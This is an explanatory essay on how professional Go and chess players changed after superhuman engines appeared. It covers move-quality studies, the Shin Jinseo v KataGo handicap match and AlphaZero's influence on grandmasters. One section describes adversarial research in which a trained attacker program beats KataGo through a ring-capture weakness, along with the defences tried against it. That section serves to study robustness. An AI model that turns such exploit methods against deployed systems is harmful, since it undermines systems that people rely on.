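The spike ended because the divergence compares each year only with the one before. If players adopt new openings in 2018 and keep them, the figure rises once and then falls. A return to the old level therefore shows that change has slowed, but doesn't show whether players have gone back to their old moves. Lee Sedol believes that after years of studying engines, players understand them better and have begun to play a human style of Go again. Choi and colleagues' figures stop in 2021, too early to test whether the variety of corner patterns has recovered.

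### Strategic tension and the middle game

Cerioli and colleagues looked beyond the opening and studied what they call strategic tension. They treat each position as a network of linked groups of stones and contested empty areas. To measure a link, they have KataGo estimate who will own each part of the board, then add a stone at a random empty point and repeat the estimate. Two areas are strongly linked if their ownership tends to shift at the same time, whether towards the same player or opposite ones. Links weaken with distance and also depend on the size of a contested area and the number of empty points next to a group.

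Tension measures how strongly the whole network is connected, and is calculated as the largest eigenvalue of the table of link strengths. Two areas joined by a link of strength 1 have a tension of 1. When every pair of areas has a link of strength 1, three areas have a tension of 2 and four have a tension of 3. When tension is high, many unsettled areas depend on one another, so a single move can affect several of them.

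The study adds up the average tension over the first 200 moves of professional games. The total stayed fairly level from 1980 to 2007, began to climb after 2008, peaked in 2016–2019 and then settled above its earlier level. Professionals since 2016 come close to Leela Zero on this measure. General improvement probably doesn't explain the rise, because stronger players tend to create less tension than weaker ones. Beginners create a lot of it through cramped fights and frequent captures.

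Cerioli and colleagues conclude that professionals learned this style from AI, but the early start of the rise counts against this. They note that the rise coincided with the first programs to use Monte Carlo tree search, such as Crazy Stone. However, those programs played at the level of strong amateurs, so professionals had little reason to imitate them. Something else probably influenced professionals before 2016. One possibility is online play, since Beheim found that openings had been changing faster since the arrival of the internet. The sample also combines international cups with Japanese title matches, and a change in their proportions could affect the average. With only a dozen four-year periods to compare, it is hard to tell how much AlphaGo added to the existing trend.

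The tension study covers the middle game, where positions rarely repeat and players can't rely on memorised sequences for long. A change there would be better evidence than a new joseki that players were applying ideas from engines. In tournaments between programs of mixed strength, the programs play farther from the previous move and touch enemy stones less often than professionals do. Since 2016, professionals have instead played slightly closer to the previous move and touched enemy stones slightly more often, so they have not simply copied the engines' visible habits.

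## Whether professional Go players now choose better moves

Taking up the early 3-3 invasion and dropping old joseki did not necessarily make professionals play better. To find out whether their moves improved, researchers used an engine to analyze tens of thousands of professional games, comparing each human move with the engine's choice. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020) did this for Korean professionals. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined games dating back to 1950. The team that counted corner patterns also graded opening moves. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023) covered the years before and after the first strong public engines were released, and was published in the *Strategic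 Management Journal* in 2025.

| Study | Years | Moves graded | Part of the game | Engine used as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shin, Kim and Kim | 2014–2020 | 1.36 million | All | Leela Zero |
| Shin and colleagues | 1950–2021 | 5.86 million | Moves 1–60 | KataGo |
| Choi and colleagues | 2015–2019 | 749,190 | Mainly moves 1–30 | Leela Zero |

All three studies found that professionals' moves improved after strong engines became publicly available, at least early in the game. People disagree about whether the players understand Go better or have memorised more of the engines' moves.

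### How a move gets its score

For the study that goes back to 1950, KataGo simulated 10,000 continuations for each of the 5.8 million moves, about 58 billion in all. The study then gave each human move a score, the Decision Quality Index:

quality = 100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the human move)

Both win rates are the percentage chance that the player about to move will win. Suppose Black would have a 51% chance of winning after KataGo's choice, but plays a move that leaves a 48.5% chance. That move scores 100 − (51 − 48.5) = 97.5. A move that matches KataGo's choice scores 100, even if the player is losing badly or played it from memory. About 40% of the professionals' moves matched KataGo's choice.

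Shin and colleagues used each player's median score for each year to estimate that year's effect on scores, after allowing for differences between players. The estimated effect hardly changed from 1950 to 2016, then rose sharply. On average, moves made after the arrival of superhuman engines scored about 0.6 points higher than those made before.

Because the method compares players with themselves, it would miss progress that came from each generation starting out stronger than the last. The professionals of 2015 may therefore have been better than those of 1950, despite the flat stretch. The later rise cannot have come only from strong newcomers replacing weaker players, so people who were already professionals must have improved.

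### Whether new moves explain the gain

The study also measures how early a game departs from every earlier game in its database:

novelty = 60 − the number of the first new move

A move is new if no earlier game began with the same sequence up to and including that move. A game whose first new move is move 10 has a novelty of 50. Novelty fell slowly for decades, since each year's games left fewer sequences untried, and then rose sharply after 2016–2017. The rise is compatible with the loss of variety in corner patterns over the same period. A new corner pattern that everyone plays can still make a whole-board sequence new, because the stones in the other corners differ.

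To relate novelty to move quality, Shin and colleagues compared the first new move of each game with all the other moves, controlling for the player and the move number. The scores below are relative to an ordinary move played before superhuman engines existed.

| | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other moves | 0 | +0.60 | 0.60 |
| First new move of the game | −0.61 | +0.50 | 1.11 |

New moves used to be clearly worse than other moves, but they are now only about 0.1 points worse. Players have apparently become better at choosing when and how to leave known sequences.

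The study's title credits novelty with more than these figures support. The study graded 60 moves per game, only one of which was the game's first new move. That move improved more than the others but contributed only about 3% of the total improvement. Novelty may have helped indirectly, by leading to positions that players also handled better. Shin and colleagues found an association and left the question of whether novelty caused the improvement to later research.

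### What changed in the first 30 moves

Choi and colleagues divide their data at February 2017, when an update to Leela brought AlphaGo's methods to the public. Before then, each opening move by a professional lowered the player's chance of winning by an average of 2.47 percentage points compared with Leela Zero's top move. Afterwards, the average loss was 0.756 points, or 30.5%, smaller. Players also chose the engine's top move more often. Engines are banned during professional games, so the players must have learned these moves beforehand.

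Choi and colleagues fitted a separate trend to the period after Leela's update and found that the improvement grew from about 0.2 points in the first full quarter to 1.3 points by the end of 2019. Part of the reason may be that Leela was much weaker than Leela Zero and its successors. But the improvement would also have been gradual if players needed time to learn.

Large mistakes also became rarer. In the study, an error is a drop of ten percentage points or more in a player's estimated chance of winning from one of their moves to the next. Errors fell by 33.7%, from about one per player in every six openings to one in every nine. The biggest drop in a player's opening shrank by 21.9%, from about 6.5 points to 5.1. Players can avoid such errors just by remembering which popular moves engines rate poorly, so the result is as consistent with copying as with deeper learning.

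Because nobody has records of which professionals trained with engines, or how much, Choi and colleagues compared groups that probably used them to different degrees. Players under 27 improved 0.20 to 0.27 points more than older players, and the gain was largest in games between two younger players. Professionals in China and South Korea improved more than those in Japan, where AlphaGo never played a match and people searched for it online far less. Since all these groups had some access to engines, the comparisons probably understate the engines' effect.

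The study also found no gain after the 2015 release of Crazy Stone, a program much weaker than professionals, so having a computer to practise against was evidently not enough to improve play. The new engines helped players at every level. By the end of the period, the top tenth had cut their losses by up to 44.8% and the weakest by up to 49.3%, so the gap between them narrowed slightly.

Better openings went together with more wins. Younger players won 53.1% of their games against older ones in 2015–2016 and 58.5% in 2017–2019. After adjusting for rank and other differences, Choi and colleagues estimated the younger players' added chance of winning at 2.4 percentage points. Better opening moves account for only about a fifth of that. The rest must come from something else, such as stronger play later in the game or a decline among the older players.

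These comparisons are strong evidence that professionals learned from engines, but they do not show whether players are copying engine moves or applying ideas learned from them. Younger players might improve more just because they spend more time memorising engine lines.

### Korean players who were in the army

Shin, Kim and Kim compared professionals' moves from before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, from the 19 months after the match, and from October 2017 onward, when Leela Zero appeared. In the middle period, professionals could see AlphaGo's moves but could not use the program themselves, and their own moves barely improved. After October 2017, their average loss per move fell markedly over the first 50 moves.

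Other changes in professional Go might have produced the same pattern, so Shin, Kim and Kim used a comparison group of professionals who were doing military service when the engines became available, and so had no access to them for at least six months. South Korean men must serve for 18 to 24 months before they turn 29. Soldiers could play in at most one tournament a month, and they had neither the time nor a powerful enough computer to study with an engine.

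The soldiers' moves did not improve significantly. After October 2017, players with access to the engines reduced their average loss per move by 0.278 percentage points more than the soldiers did. To check whether military service itself explained the difference, the study made a similar comparison for players who served in 2015, before AlphaGo's match with Lee. It found no significant effect, although the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a modest one.

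Between March 2016 and October 2017, players outside the army made a statistically insignificant gain of 0.076 points relative to the soldiers. Shin, Kim and Kim conclude that professionals began to choose better moves only when they could see an engine's reasoning and not just its moves. The army figures alone cannot establish this, because the estimate's uncertainty range runs from a loss of about 0.18 points to a gain of about 0.34, and the true effect could have been as large as the later one. Better evidence is that Korean professionals as a whole hardly improved in those 19 months.

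However, the two periods differed in the examples available to players as well as in access to reasoning. Until Leela Zero appeared, players had only a small number of AlphaGo's games, including the five against Lee, Master's 60 online wins around the start of 2017, and 50 games AlphaGo played against itself, which DeepMind released in May 2017. With an engine at home, they could generate as many moves as they liked in positions from their own games. Players may have improved because they saw far more examples, including ones closer to their own mistakes.

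The new software let players try a move and see how the engine would punish it. In a fight, this can show why the move fails, for example because White has a cut three moves later. In a quiet position, the player may learn only that one move is two percentage points better than another. Seeing thousands of such comparisons could train a player's intuition without teaching any reasoning that the player could state.

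The army comparison is good evidence that access to engines improved play. It does not test whether players could explain the engine's choices, and memorization could account for the better scores over the first 50 moves.

### Could players have memorised the better moves?

Shin and colleagues tested in several ways whether players in the longer record had only memorised KataGo's top moves. If they had, moves that differed from KataGo's should not have improved. When the researchers removed the 40% of moves that matched, the rest still showed a similar rise in quality after 2016.

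The study also examined moves later in the opening. By move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence that no earlier game contained, so players could not have memorised the best move for the whole board. The quality of moves 21 to 50 still rose, as did the quality of replies made just after an opponent departed from KataGo's choices, when a memorised line should have run out.

Similar checks supported the rise in novelty. Players left known sequences earlier even when their first new move was not KataGo's choice. When Shin and colleagues added 600,000 moves from engine games to the database, as if those games had taken place before AlphaGo, the trend hardly changed. Players therefore weren't just repeating complete openings from engine games.

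The Go teacher who warned that people overestimate what they learn from engines is also a competitive player, and argues in *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* that these tests are based on a misunderstanding of how Go players memorise. Chess players memorise whole positions, whereas Go players memorise joseki for one corner at a time, and early in the game the corners affect one another only a little. The teacher gives the example of a practice game at move 36. The position had been new since move 7, according to an online database of 80,000 games, yet both players had memorised every move they had made for that part of the board.

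The critic also points out that an early position often has more than ten moves of nearly equal value, and that strong players know many of them. If an opponent plays the engine's third choice, the player may still have memorized the reply. The same knowledge would improve moves that differ from the engine's first choice, because a player who remembers its second and third choices loses very little by playing them. The critic says that only five to ten moves before move 60 require a real decision in a typical tournament game.

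This criticism largely undermines the tests as evidence against memorisation, because a new whole-board sequence can consist entirely of familiar corner sequences. But it does not show that players only memorised patterns. The right joseki depends on the surrounding stones, so choosing the right memorised sequence at move 30 already requires a modest ability to apply what was learned. The gain at moves 21 to 50 could come from better choices of this kind, from knowing more sequences, or from both.

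A better test would examine how professionals reply to bad local moves that belong to no known joseki. If they answer those moves better now than they did before 2016, memory would be a poor explanation for the improvement. The researchers have published the data behind their scores, so someone could attempt this test without grading every game again.

### Play after the opening

Shin, Kim and Kim's curves for the periods before AlphaGo and after Leela Zero coincide for moves 51 to 140. The critic considers this the most important finding in the research, because the first 60 moves seldom decide a professional game. In this view, players can now repeat an engine's openings but do not understand them well enough to play better afterward.

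These studies score moves by win rate, which supports part of this argument because it exaggerates the importance of mistakes in the opening, when games are usually close. On the critic's computer, White has a 60% chance of winning from an empty board with 7.5 points of compensation for moving second, but only 44% with 6.5 points. A one-point mistake early in a close game can therefore lower a player's chance of winning by about 16 percentage points, giving a quality score of 84. A player whose chance has already fallen to 10% cannot score below 90, however bad the move.

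A rough estimate from the critic's figures puts the value of the improved openings at less than one point on the board. Choi and colleagues found a gain of 0.756 percentage points per move, which adds up to about 11 percentage points over a player's first 15 moves. Cerioli and colleagues report that, by KataGo's estimate, professional games since 2016 have ended with a median lead of 12.4 points.

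But the same flaw in the measure weakens the claim that later play has not improved. If both players now open better, the game is likely to be closer at move 60, and a mistake that loses the same number of points then lowers the win rate more than it used to. Professionals could therefore be losing fewer points in the middle game while their average loss in win rate stays the same. The middle game may also have become harder, because Cerioli and colleagues found that more unsettled areas now depend on one another. Playing equally well in harder positions would be an improvement.

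Results from Choi and colleagues allow another indirect check. Younger players' extra gain averaged 0.203 percentage points per move over the first 30 moves and 0.050 over the first 180. If the extra gain had stopped completely at move 30, the 180-move average would have been about 0.034. Their extra gain after move 30 would therefore be roughly 0.02 points per move, a tenth of that in the opening. This estimate is rough because many games end before move 180, and a figure so small might be due to chance. At most it suggests a weak effect beyond the opening.

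Counting points on the board instead of percentages would avoid much of this trouble. Cerioli and colleagues did this for 200 professional games played since 2016, treating any move that lost more than three points as an error. In games that were still close, professionals made almost no errors in the first 40 moves. Between moves 80 and 150, about 5–10% of their moves were errors, and the rate approached 15% between moves 170 and 190. The study doesn't give the same figures for games before 2016, so it can't show whether the middle game has changed.

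Shin, Kim and Kim suggest that the middle game may be too complex, and too different from one game to the next, for players to find general lessons in it. Similarly, a commenter on the teacher's later essay, *how go players disempower themselves to ai*, suggests that most of what people can learn from engines may concern the first 60 moves. If so, players could have understood what they copied and still improved little later in the game. But some lessons from the opening should carry over. A player who understood why engines value walls less than people did should also judge walls better at move 90. The lack of any clear gain in the middle game therefore suggests that most professionals did not understand the engines' moves that well.

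### When the judge is also the teacher

An engine gives a high score to anyone who plays like an engine. If professionals copied a bad habit of Leela Zero's, their scores from Leela Zero would still improve. In one cheating case, a Korean professional secretly used an engine during an online tournament match in September 2020 and later confessed. Shin, Kim and Kim found that the player lost an average of 1.02 percentage points per move in the first 50 moves of that match, against 2.35 in 51 other games. They present this as a check on their measure, and it is one, but it also shows that players can score well with moves they did not find themselves.

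Results between human players provide a more independent check on Leela Zero's evaluations. Up to move 150, winners lost an average of 3.43 percentage points per move and losers 3.88. If the evaluations were unrelated to good play, winners' moves should score no better than losers' moves. But the games run from 2014 to 2020, so some winners may just have been better at imitating engines. Comparing only games played before AlphaGo would rule this out.

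In the openings that Choi and colleagues studied, each extra percentage point of average move quality was associated with a chance of winning about 2.6 percentage points higher. This advantage is small, as is the value of the opening gain on the board, but it comes from the results of games between people. KataGo and Leela Zero, which judged the moves, come from separate projects, but both learned through self-play with methods based on AlphaGo Zero's. They may therefore share some mistakes, which makes their agreement weaker evidence.

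Even if the engine is right, its best move may not be best for a human, because its win rate assumes strong play from both sides afterwards. KataGo may find the one reply ten moves later that justifies the move, while a human who copies the move gets into trouble. If this happened often, professionals should have started to lose more per move after the opening. They did not between moves 51 and 140, so the openings they took from engines do not seem to have led them into positions they handle worse.

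The objection therefore limits what the scores mean but doesn't overturn the finding that opening play improved. Engines beat every professional in ordinary games and evaluate most openings better than any human. Their evaluations are less reliable in some unusual positions. Cerioli and colleagues warn that certain arrangements of groups can systematically mislead neural networks, in which case a human move that the engine marks as a mistake may be better than the engine's choice.

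## Human wins against Go programs

No professional can expect to beat a modern Go engine in an even game, but people have beaten KataGo in two ways. In July 2026, Shin Jinseo, the world's top-ranked player, won a match with two handicap stones. A few years earlier, the American amateur Kellin Pelrine won without a handicap, using a strategy that researchers had found by training a program to beat KataGo. Unlike the statistical gains in move quality, these wins do not depend on an engine's evaluation of the moves.

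### The conditions in Seoul

Shin played KataGo at a television studio in Seoul on 17, 19 and 21 July. He took Black, with two stones already on the board. He had five hours per game, then 30 seconds a move. KataGo had 20 seconds a move on four Nvidia RTX 3090 graphics cards and had to stop computing while Shin was thinking, according to 羊城晚报. Shin could resign only if he was at least 30 points behind or had lost a large group.

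KataGo also has a handicap mode, learned from games in which one side could search further than the other. In this mode it plays more aggressive moves, which an opponent who searches less will struggle to answer. The American Go teacher Nate Morse told Lantz, in *go lives*, that the organisers had toned down some of these features for the match.

### What two stones are worth

Since moving first is worth about seven points to either player, a whole turn is worth about 14. A two-stone handicap gives Black the first move and an extra turn, and in this match KataGo received only half a point in compensation. By this arithmetic, Shin began about 20 points ahead.

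Published estimates are slightly lower, probably because a second stone adds a little less than the first. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) puts the advantage at about 17 points, and Morse at 18 to 18.5. A learner who reviewed Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026), a video course on the match, got 19 from an engine. All these figures exceed the median final lead in recent professional games, so a professional who started that far ahead of another would very likely win.

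Engines usually beat professionals even when giving them a two-stone handicap. On the Fox Go server, any professional can challenge FineArt, an engine from the Chinese company Tencent, and receive two stones. Morse estimates that FineArt wins about 90% of these games, and slightly fewer against the very best players. Professionals who do win usually win by half a point, or at most by three and a half.

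The FineArt games are casual, with one minute per move. Morse describes the Seoul match as the first serious one, with substantial prize money, between the top human player and an engine that was certainly superhuman. Lee Sedol and the Chinese champion Ke Jie had played without handicap stones in the matches they lost in 2016 and 2017. In practice games, Shin had never beaten an engine with two stones, and had a chance only with three.

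### How Shin lost the first game and won the next two

In game 1, KataGo first surprised Shin on move 3 by approaching a corner from an unusual distance. Shin said afterwards that this made all his preparation useless and that he had wanted to ask for a restart. According to Morse, Shin took the move as a sign that KataGo was trying to exploit him instead of playing the best moves, so he played too defensively. He made no clear mistakes in the opening, but his lead slowly shrank.

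At move 90, Shin made a slightly inaccurate push. KataGo took advantage at once, forcing Shin to try to capture a white group in the centre, the kind of group engines are especially good at saving. The attack failed, Shin lost a large group of his own in the lower left, and he resigned. He had hoped to lead by about 13 points in the middle game, which he thought would be enough to give him a chance going into the endgame.

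For game 2, Shin chose Mi Yuting's flying dagger, one of the largest and most complicated joseki. It fills much of the board early, leaving KataGo less room to catch up. Professionals still make mistakes in this sequence against one another, but Shin had memorised the correct moves by studying KataGo, and the opening went as he had planned.

Morse thinks KataGo entered the sequence because it would be hard for a weaker opponent. That explanation fits KataGo's handicap mode better than the toned-down version used in this match. In its normal mode, KataGo evaluates a position as if both sides will play at its own level. Shin's memorised answers let him play at that level for as long as the sequence lasted.

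KataGo narrowed Shin's lead in the middle game, and at one point he thought he was losing. He calmed himself, found the right reply and then played the endgame accurately. He won by 4.5 points, having given up about 14 points of his starting lead. The game lasted nearly 300 moves and took four hours and 50 minutes.

Shin gave up only about seven points in game 3. The Seoul Shinmun reported that he concentrated on territory, avoided fights, and won the final game by 11.5 points in 221 moves. Morse had never heard of a professional beating FineArt by so much with a two-stone handicap. The margin may exaggerate how well Shin played, though, because a player who is behind often has to take risks that lose more points when they fail.

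### What Shin had learned from engines

Shin's moves match the engine's choice far more often than average, and his nickname is a pun on the Korean word for artificial intelligence. But he said after the match that he had played his own Go instead of imitating AI, according to 이데일리's *AI 흉내보다 내 바둑 뒀다"...카타고 2연승 거둔 '인간 최강' 신진서* (2026).

Both descriptions fit game 2. Shin copied the joseki's moves from KataGo, but choosing that joseki to shrink the board was a different kind of decision. An engine can value two moves equally even when one leads to a position that is much harder for a person to play, so Shin had to judge for himself which positions he could hold against KataGo.

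Shin seems to study with this in mind. In a passage in Go Magic's *Learning from Pro autobiographies #4*, he writes that real study with AI means imagining and calculating moves beyond the ones it recommends.

Morse even thinks that Shin calculated sequences better than KataGo in all three games. According to Morse, Shin could see where several lines led but, unlike KataGo, could not tell whether he would end up winning by nine points, eight or seven. KataGo's developer similarly said that the difficulty with move 37 was in judging the resulting positions. The games themselves fit Morse's view less well, since Shin lost game 1 in a fight and won game 3 by avoiding fights. One teacher's impression isn't enough to settle the matter. Counting the points each side lost in tactical and quiet positions would be a fairer test.

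Shin's reluctance to fight may also have had a psychological cause. 羊城晚报 observes that when an engine starts a fight or leaves a weak group undefended, a human opponent assumes it already has an answer. A professional would be more willing to challenge such a move from another professional.

### How large the gap is now

If Shin's chance of winning each game had been 10%, the usual figure for professionals against FineArt, he would have had about a 3% chance of winning at least two of the three. His real chance under the Seoul conditions was therefore probably higher, but three games are far too few to estimate it.

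Those conditions helped Shin considerably, because he had hours to think, while KataGo had seconds and could not compute during his turns. With five hours, he seems to have been roughly two stones weaker than this restricted KataGo. He would presumably need a larger handicap against KataGo with more time, better hardware and its full handicap mode. Morse says the sponsors hope to hold a match every year and may lift some of the restrictions in the next one, and Shin has asked for harder terms.

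It is less clear whether the gap has narrowed. The Busan Ilbo quoted Shin as certain that he had narrowed it, but not that he had beaten AI. According to Go Magic, the match was meant to show that people can learn to play better with AI's help. An earlier match on the same terms would help show this, but there wasn't one. Shin's record in practice games is the closest comparison, but we would need to know how much time and computing power each side had. Engines have also improved since 2016, so professionals could have become much stronger without narrowing the gap.

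### A program trained to beat KataGo

*'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026) reports that Shin was the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* called him the first human to defeat KataGo. That claim is less defensible because Pelrine had already beaten KataGo repeatedly in even games online, and had also won after giving it nine handicap stones.

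Pelrine's method came from an attacker program that Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained in games against a fixed copy of KataGo, as described in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). In self-play, a program predicts its opponent's replies with its own network, but the attacker's tree search used KataGo's network to predict them. The attacker also learned only from its own moves in these games, so its training rewarded whatever beat KataGo, whether or not it was good Go.

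The first weakness the attacker found was little more than a loophole. When KataGo played without search, the attacker could get it to pass too early and lose under the scoring rules for computer Go. Wang and colleagues blocked this by not letting KataGo pass while it could still affect the result, and then trained a new attacker.

The new attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounds the ring from the outside and captures it. A surrounded group in Go is normally safe only if it can enclose two separate empty areas, called eyes, because the opponent cannot fill both at once. KataGo wrongly evaluates the ring as safe. It typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before the capture.

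With 4,096 search passes per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best humans, but the attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against it. With 10 million passes, which would take more than an hour per move on an expensive home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

The attacker is otherwise a poor Go player, and human amateurs beat it easily. KataGo beats professionals, so its strength in ordinary play does not reveal this weakness. Self-play is unlikely to expose it either, because both sides share the same evaluation. A program that rates its opponent's ring as safe is unlikely to attack it.

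### How Pelrine learned the method

Pelrine, the Go expert on the research team, studied records of the attacker's games and used the strategy without help from a computer. On an online Go server, Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot that had no connection to the team. Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each made 100,000 search passes per move. Other people later used the method against the engines ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

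Pelrine's games are strong evidence that he applied an idea and did not just copy moves. The rings differed from game to game, and he could adapt the plan to Leela Zero, although the attacker had trained against KataGo. Without further training, the attacker itself won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero, partly because its search kept predicting KataGo's replies.

Pelrine also knew that the plan worked because engines overestimate the safety of large rings, which is as much explanation as a player needs. A professional who adopts an engine's joseki often has no such explanation. The lesson was unusually easy to learn because capturing a large group is an obvious success, whereas judging a wall slightly better may change the score by a point or two much later. The plan exploited a weakness in the engines, so anyone who tried it against a competent human would probably lose.

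### Why the engines misjudge rings

Wang and colleagues compared the activity inside KataGo's network for two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a complete ring and one with a broken ring. The activity was fairly similar up to layer 25, but at layer 26 a few channels (sets of internal values covering the board) differed strongly. Later training on ring positions changed the same channels. These findings help locate the misjudgement in the network but do not explain how it arises.

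*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested a mechanism proposed by KataGo's developer. KataGo uses a convolutional network, in which each layer mainly combines information from neighbouring points. Such a network may learn a local method of deciding whether a group is safe, and the method may fail for larger groups. For example, it might count the same support twice as the information travels around a closed ring.

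To test this, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can directly combine information from distant parts of the board. With enough search, it reached the level of top humans and won two of three games against professionals. A retrained attacker still beat it 78% of the time using a ring, so the convolutional design cannot be the whole cause, although a transformer could also have learned a faulty local method. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that only plays an opponent with its own strengths and habits may stop exploring too soon.

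### Attempts to repair the weakness

From December 2022, KataGo's developer started 0.08% of the program's self-play games from positions in which an encirclement was under way. The original attacker soon lost almost every game, but after Wang and colleagues trained it further against the repaired networks, it won again with a slightly different ring. Tseng and colleagues repeated this with later versions. They also tried a more thorough defence, in which an attacker and a defender took turns improving against each other over nine rounds.

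| Version of the engine | Search passes per move | Games won by a newly trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, before any repair | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on some ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, with more of this training | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, with newer attacks added | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
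| Vision transformer, with no special training | 65,536 | 78% |

The percentages do not directly rank the defences, because the attackers received different amounts of training and not all the engines searched equally far. The repairs did make attacks harder. After the nine rounds, a new attacker that had used less than 5% of the defender's computing power won 81% of games when the defender made 512 search passes per move, but only 4% when it made 4,096.

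One attacker, which did not rely on rings, set up positions in which the December 2023 KataGo needlessly gave away two stones and then could not recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. It won 91% of games when KataGo used 512 search passes per move but was less effective against deeper search.

People see the different rings as versions of one trick, and a novice can learn to defend against all of them from a short explanation. KataGo's repairs came closer to copying than to applying, in the terms used for human players. The network learned to handle the rings it had trained on, but it could still lose to a ring with a new shape or a smaller group inside. Tseng and colleagues think training on a much larger and more varied set of attacks, or against a population of different opponents, might solve the problem. According to Morse, people in the computer Go community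 still look for positions that KataGo misjudges so that its training can include them.

### Learning an engine's mistakes

Professionals had practised with KataGo for years, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the ring before their attacking program did. Comparing KataGo's evaluations with those of Leela Zero or ELF OpenGo would have done little to reveal the weakness, because those engines had it too. The engines used to grade professional play therefore shared at least one serious error, although large rings are too rare to have affected the studies' averages.

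Few players are likely to learn this mistake, because people already have a sound idea of when a group is safe and can play out the capture if they doubt the engine. This understanding is an example of what Schut and colleagues call H−M, knowledge that humans have and machines lack.

Players who have replaced their own judgement with the engine's have much less protection from its errors. Many now value walls less than their teachers did, and a wall's worth may become clear only after many other decisions have affected the result. Good evidence supports the new view, including the wins of players whose openings improved most. But engines that agreed about the rings could also share an error about walls. Players who picked up a similar error would rarely lose a game because of it, so they would be unlikely to notice it.

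## Grandmaster chess after AlphaZero

By 2017, when Go professionals first had superhuman engines to practise with, chess players had owned such engines for about ten years and knew that a program could outplay them. AlphaZero still surprised them by the way it beat Stockfish, giving up pawns and even pieces for advantages that might take dozens of moves to produce results. Grandmasters studied these games closely, and some began to play differently. It is less clear that they began to play better, and the largest study of elite chess found no sign of improvement.

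### What DeepMind released

In December 2017, DeepMind released ten games from AlphaZero's match with Stockfish, while many of the world's best players were at a tournament in London. Peter Heine Nielsen, who led the team that analysed openings for then world champion Magnus Carlsen, describes the reaction in *When Magnus met AlphaZero* (2019). Players searched the accompanying paper for clues, then kept preparing with Stockfish because they had nothing else. The paper reported that AlphaZero had won 27 of 50 games as White in the main line of the Spanish Opening, Carlsen's main defence at the time. But it printed the moves only up to move 7, before most of the interesting choices.

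DeepMind released about 200 more games a year later, waiting until Carlsen had finished defending his title against Fabiano Caruana so that no new AlphaZero move could affect the match. *Game Changer* (Sadler and Regan, 2019) came out in January 2019. Matthew Sadler, a grandmaster, and Natasha Regan had seen many unpublished games. They could also ask DeepMind to run test games, and they checked their guesses about AlphaZero's style with the team that built it.

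By then players could also run Leela Chess Zero, the public program modelled on AlphaZero. According to *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022), grandmasters apparently used it heavily to find new opening moves. AlphaZero's influence after 2018 is therefore hard to separate from Leela's.

### The patterns that readers named

Chess players name each square by a letter from a to h, counting from White's left, and a number from 1 to 8, counting from White's side. Most players castle early in the game, moving the king behind a row of pawns near one corner.

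Sadler and Regan devote a chapter to AlphaZero's habit of advancing a rook's pawn (one that starts on the a-file or h-file, at the edge of the board) until it is next to the enemy king. Another chapter covers sacrifices "for time, space and damage", in which AlphaZero gave up material without a quick way to win it back.

AlphaZero also restricted its opponent's pieces in other games. In one of the ten games from 2017, it gave up a rook for a knight, and three moves later Stockfish's queen was stuck in a corner with a single legal move. In a second game, AlphaZero let Stockfish take an advanced pawn that Sadler considered one of AlphaZero's best assets, and used the time to push pawns towards Stockfish's king. At the end, the king was still shut in, and Stockfish's knight, though on a square that looked good, could not stop AlphaZero's last pawn from becoming a queen.

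Matthew Lai of DeepMind told Sadler and Regan that AlphaZero is less tied to material because it maximises its expected score. Sadler and Regan also suggest that its search method leads it towards positions that are promising in general, much as a strong player heads for a position that feels good. Stockfish evaluates a position by the best line it has found, whereas AlphaZero averages over all the lines it has tried. In one position from the match, after 64 search passes, the move AlphaZero had initially rated most likely had an expected score of 60.1%, and a pawn push it had rated less likely had 87.1%. Stockfish would have reported the higher figure, but AlphaZero rated the position at 65.7%. The effect should fade in a long search, because most passes then follow the best move and the average approaches that move's value.

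These themes are descriptions by human readers, who started with an unusual sample of games. Nielsen points out that the first ten games shaped AlphaZero's reputation as an attacker. But as Black it also often played the Berlin Defence, one of the most solid openings in chess.

### The same plan in two games

The advance of the rook's pawn is easiest to follow in the Grünfeld Defence. There, Black lets White build a strong centre and attacks it from a distance with a bishop on g7, just in front of the castled king. Stockfish does not choose the Grünfeld unless forced to, so DeepMind started some test games for Sadler and Regan from a position that led to it.

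In one of these games, which Nielsen reproduces, the players exchanged queens on moves 12 and 13. AlphaZero, playing White, advanced a pawn to e5 on move 15, which blocked the diagonal of the bishop on g7. It then pushed its h-pawn three times:

17.h4 Ne7 18.h5 Bc6 19.h6

The pawn on h6 attacked Black's bishop. The bishop could not safely take the pawn, which White's bishop and a rook protected, so its only safe retreat was the corner square h8. It had no useful moves from there, because the pawn on h6 covered g7 and White's pawn on e5 covered f6. Black's king was also trapped on g8 unless the rook beside it moved. AlphaZero went on to win, although most players would have stopped worrying about Black's king once the queens were gone.

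Carlsen used the plan as White against Shakhriyar Mamedyarov at the Norway Chess tournament in June 2019. He let Mamedyarov's queen take a pawn on a2, and then play continued:

13.h4 b5 14.h5 Bb7 15.h6 Bh8 16.e5

Black again had a bishop buried on h8 and a king with nowhere to go. Advancing the f-pawn to break out would often expose his king to a damaging diagonal check. Nielsen writes that Black was a pawn up and faced no immediate threats, "yet strategically he is lost". Mamedyarov nevertheless escaped with a draw after 46 moves.

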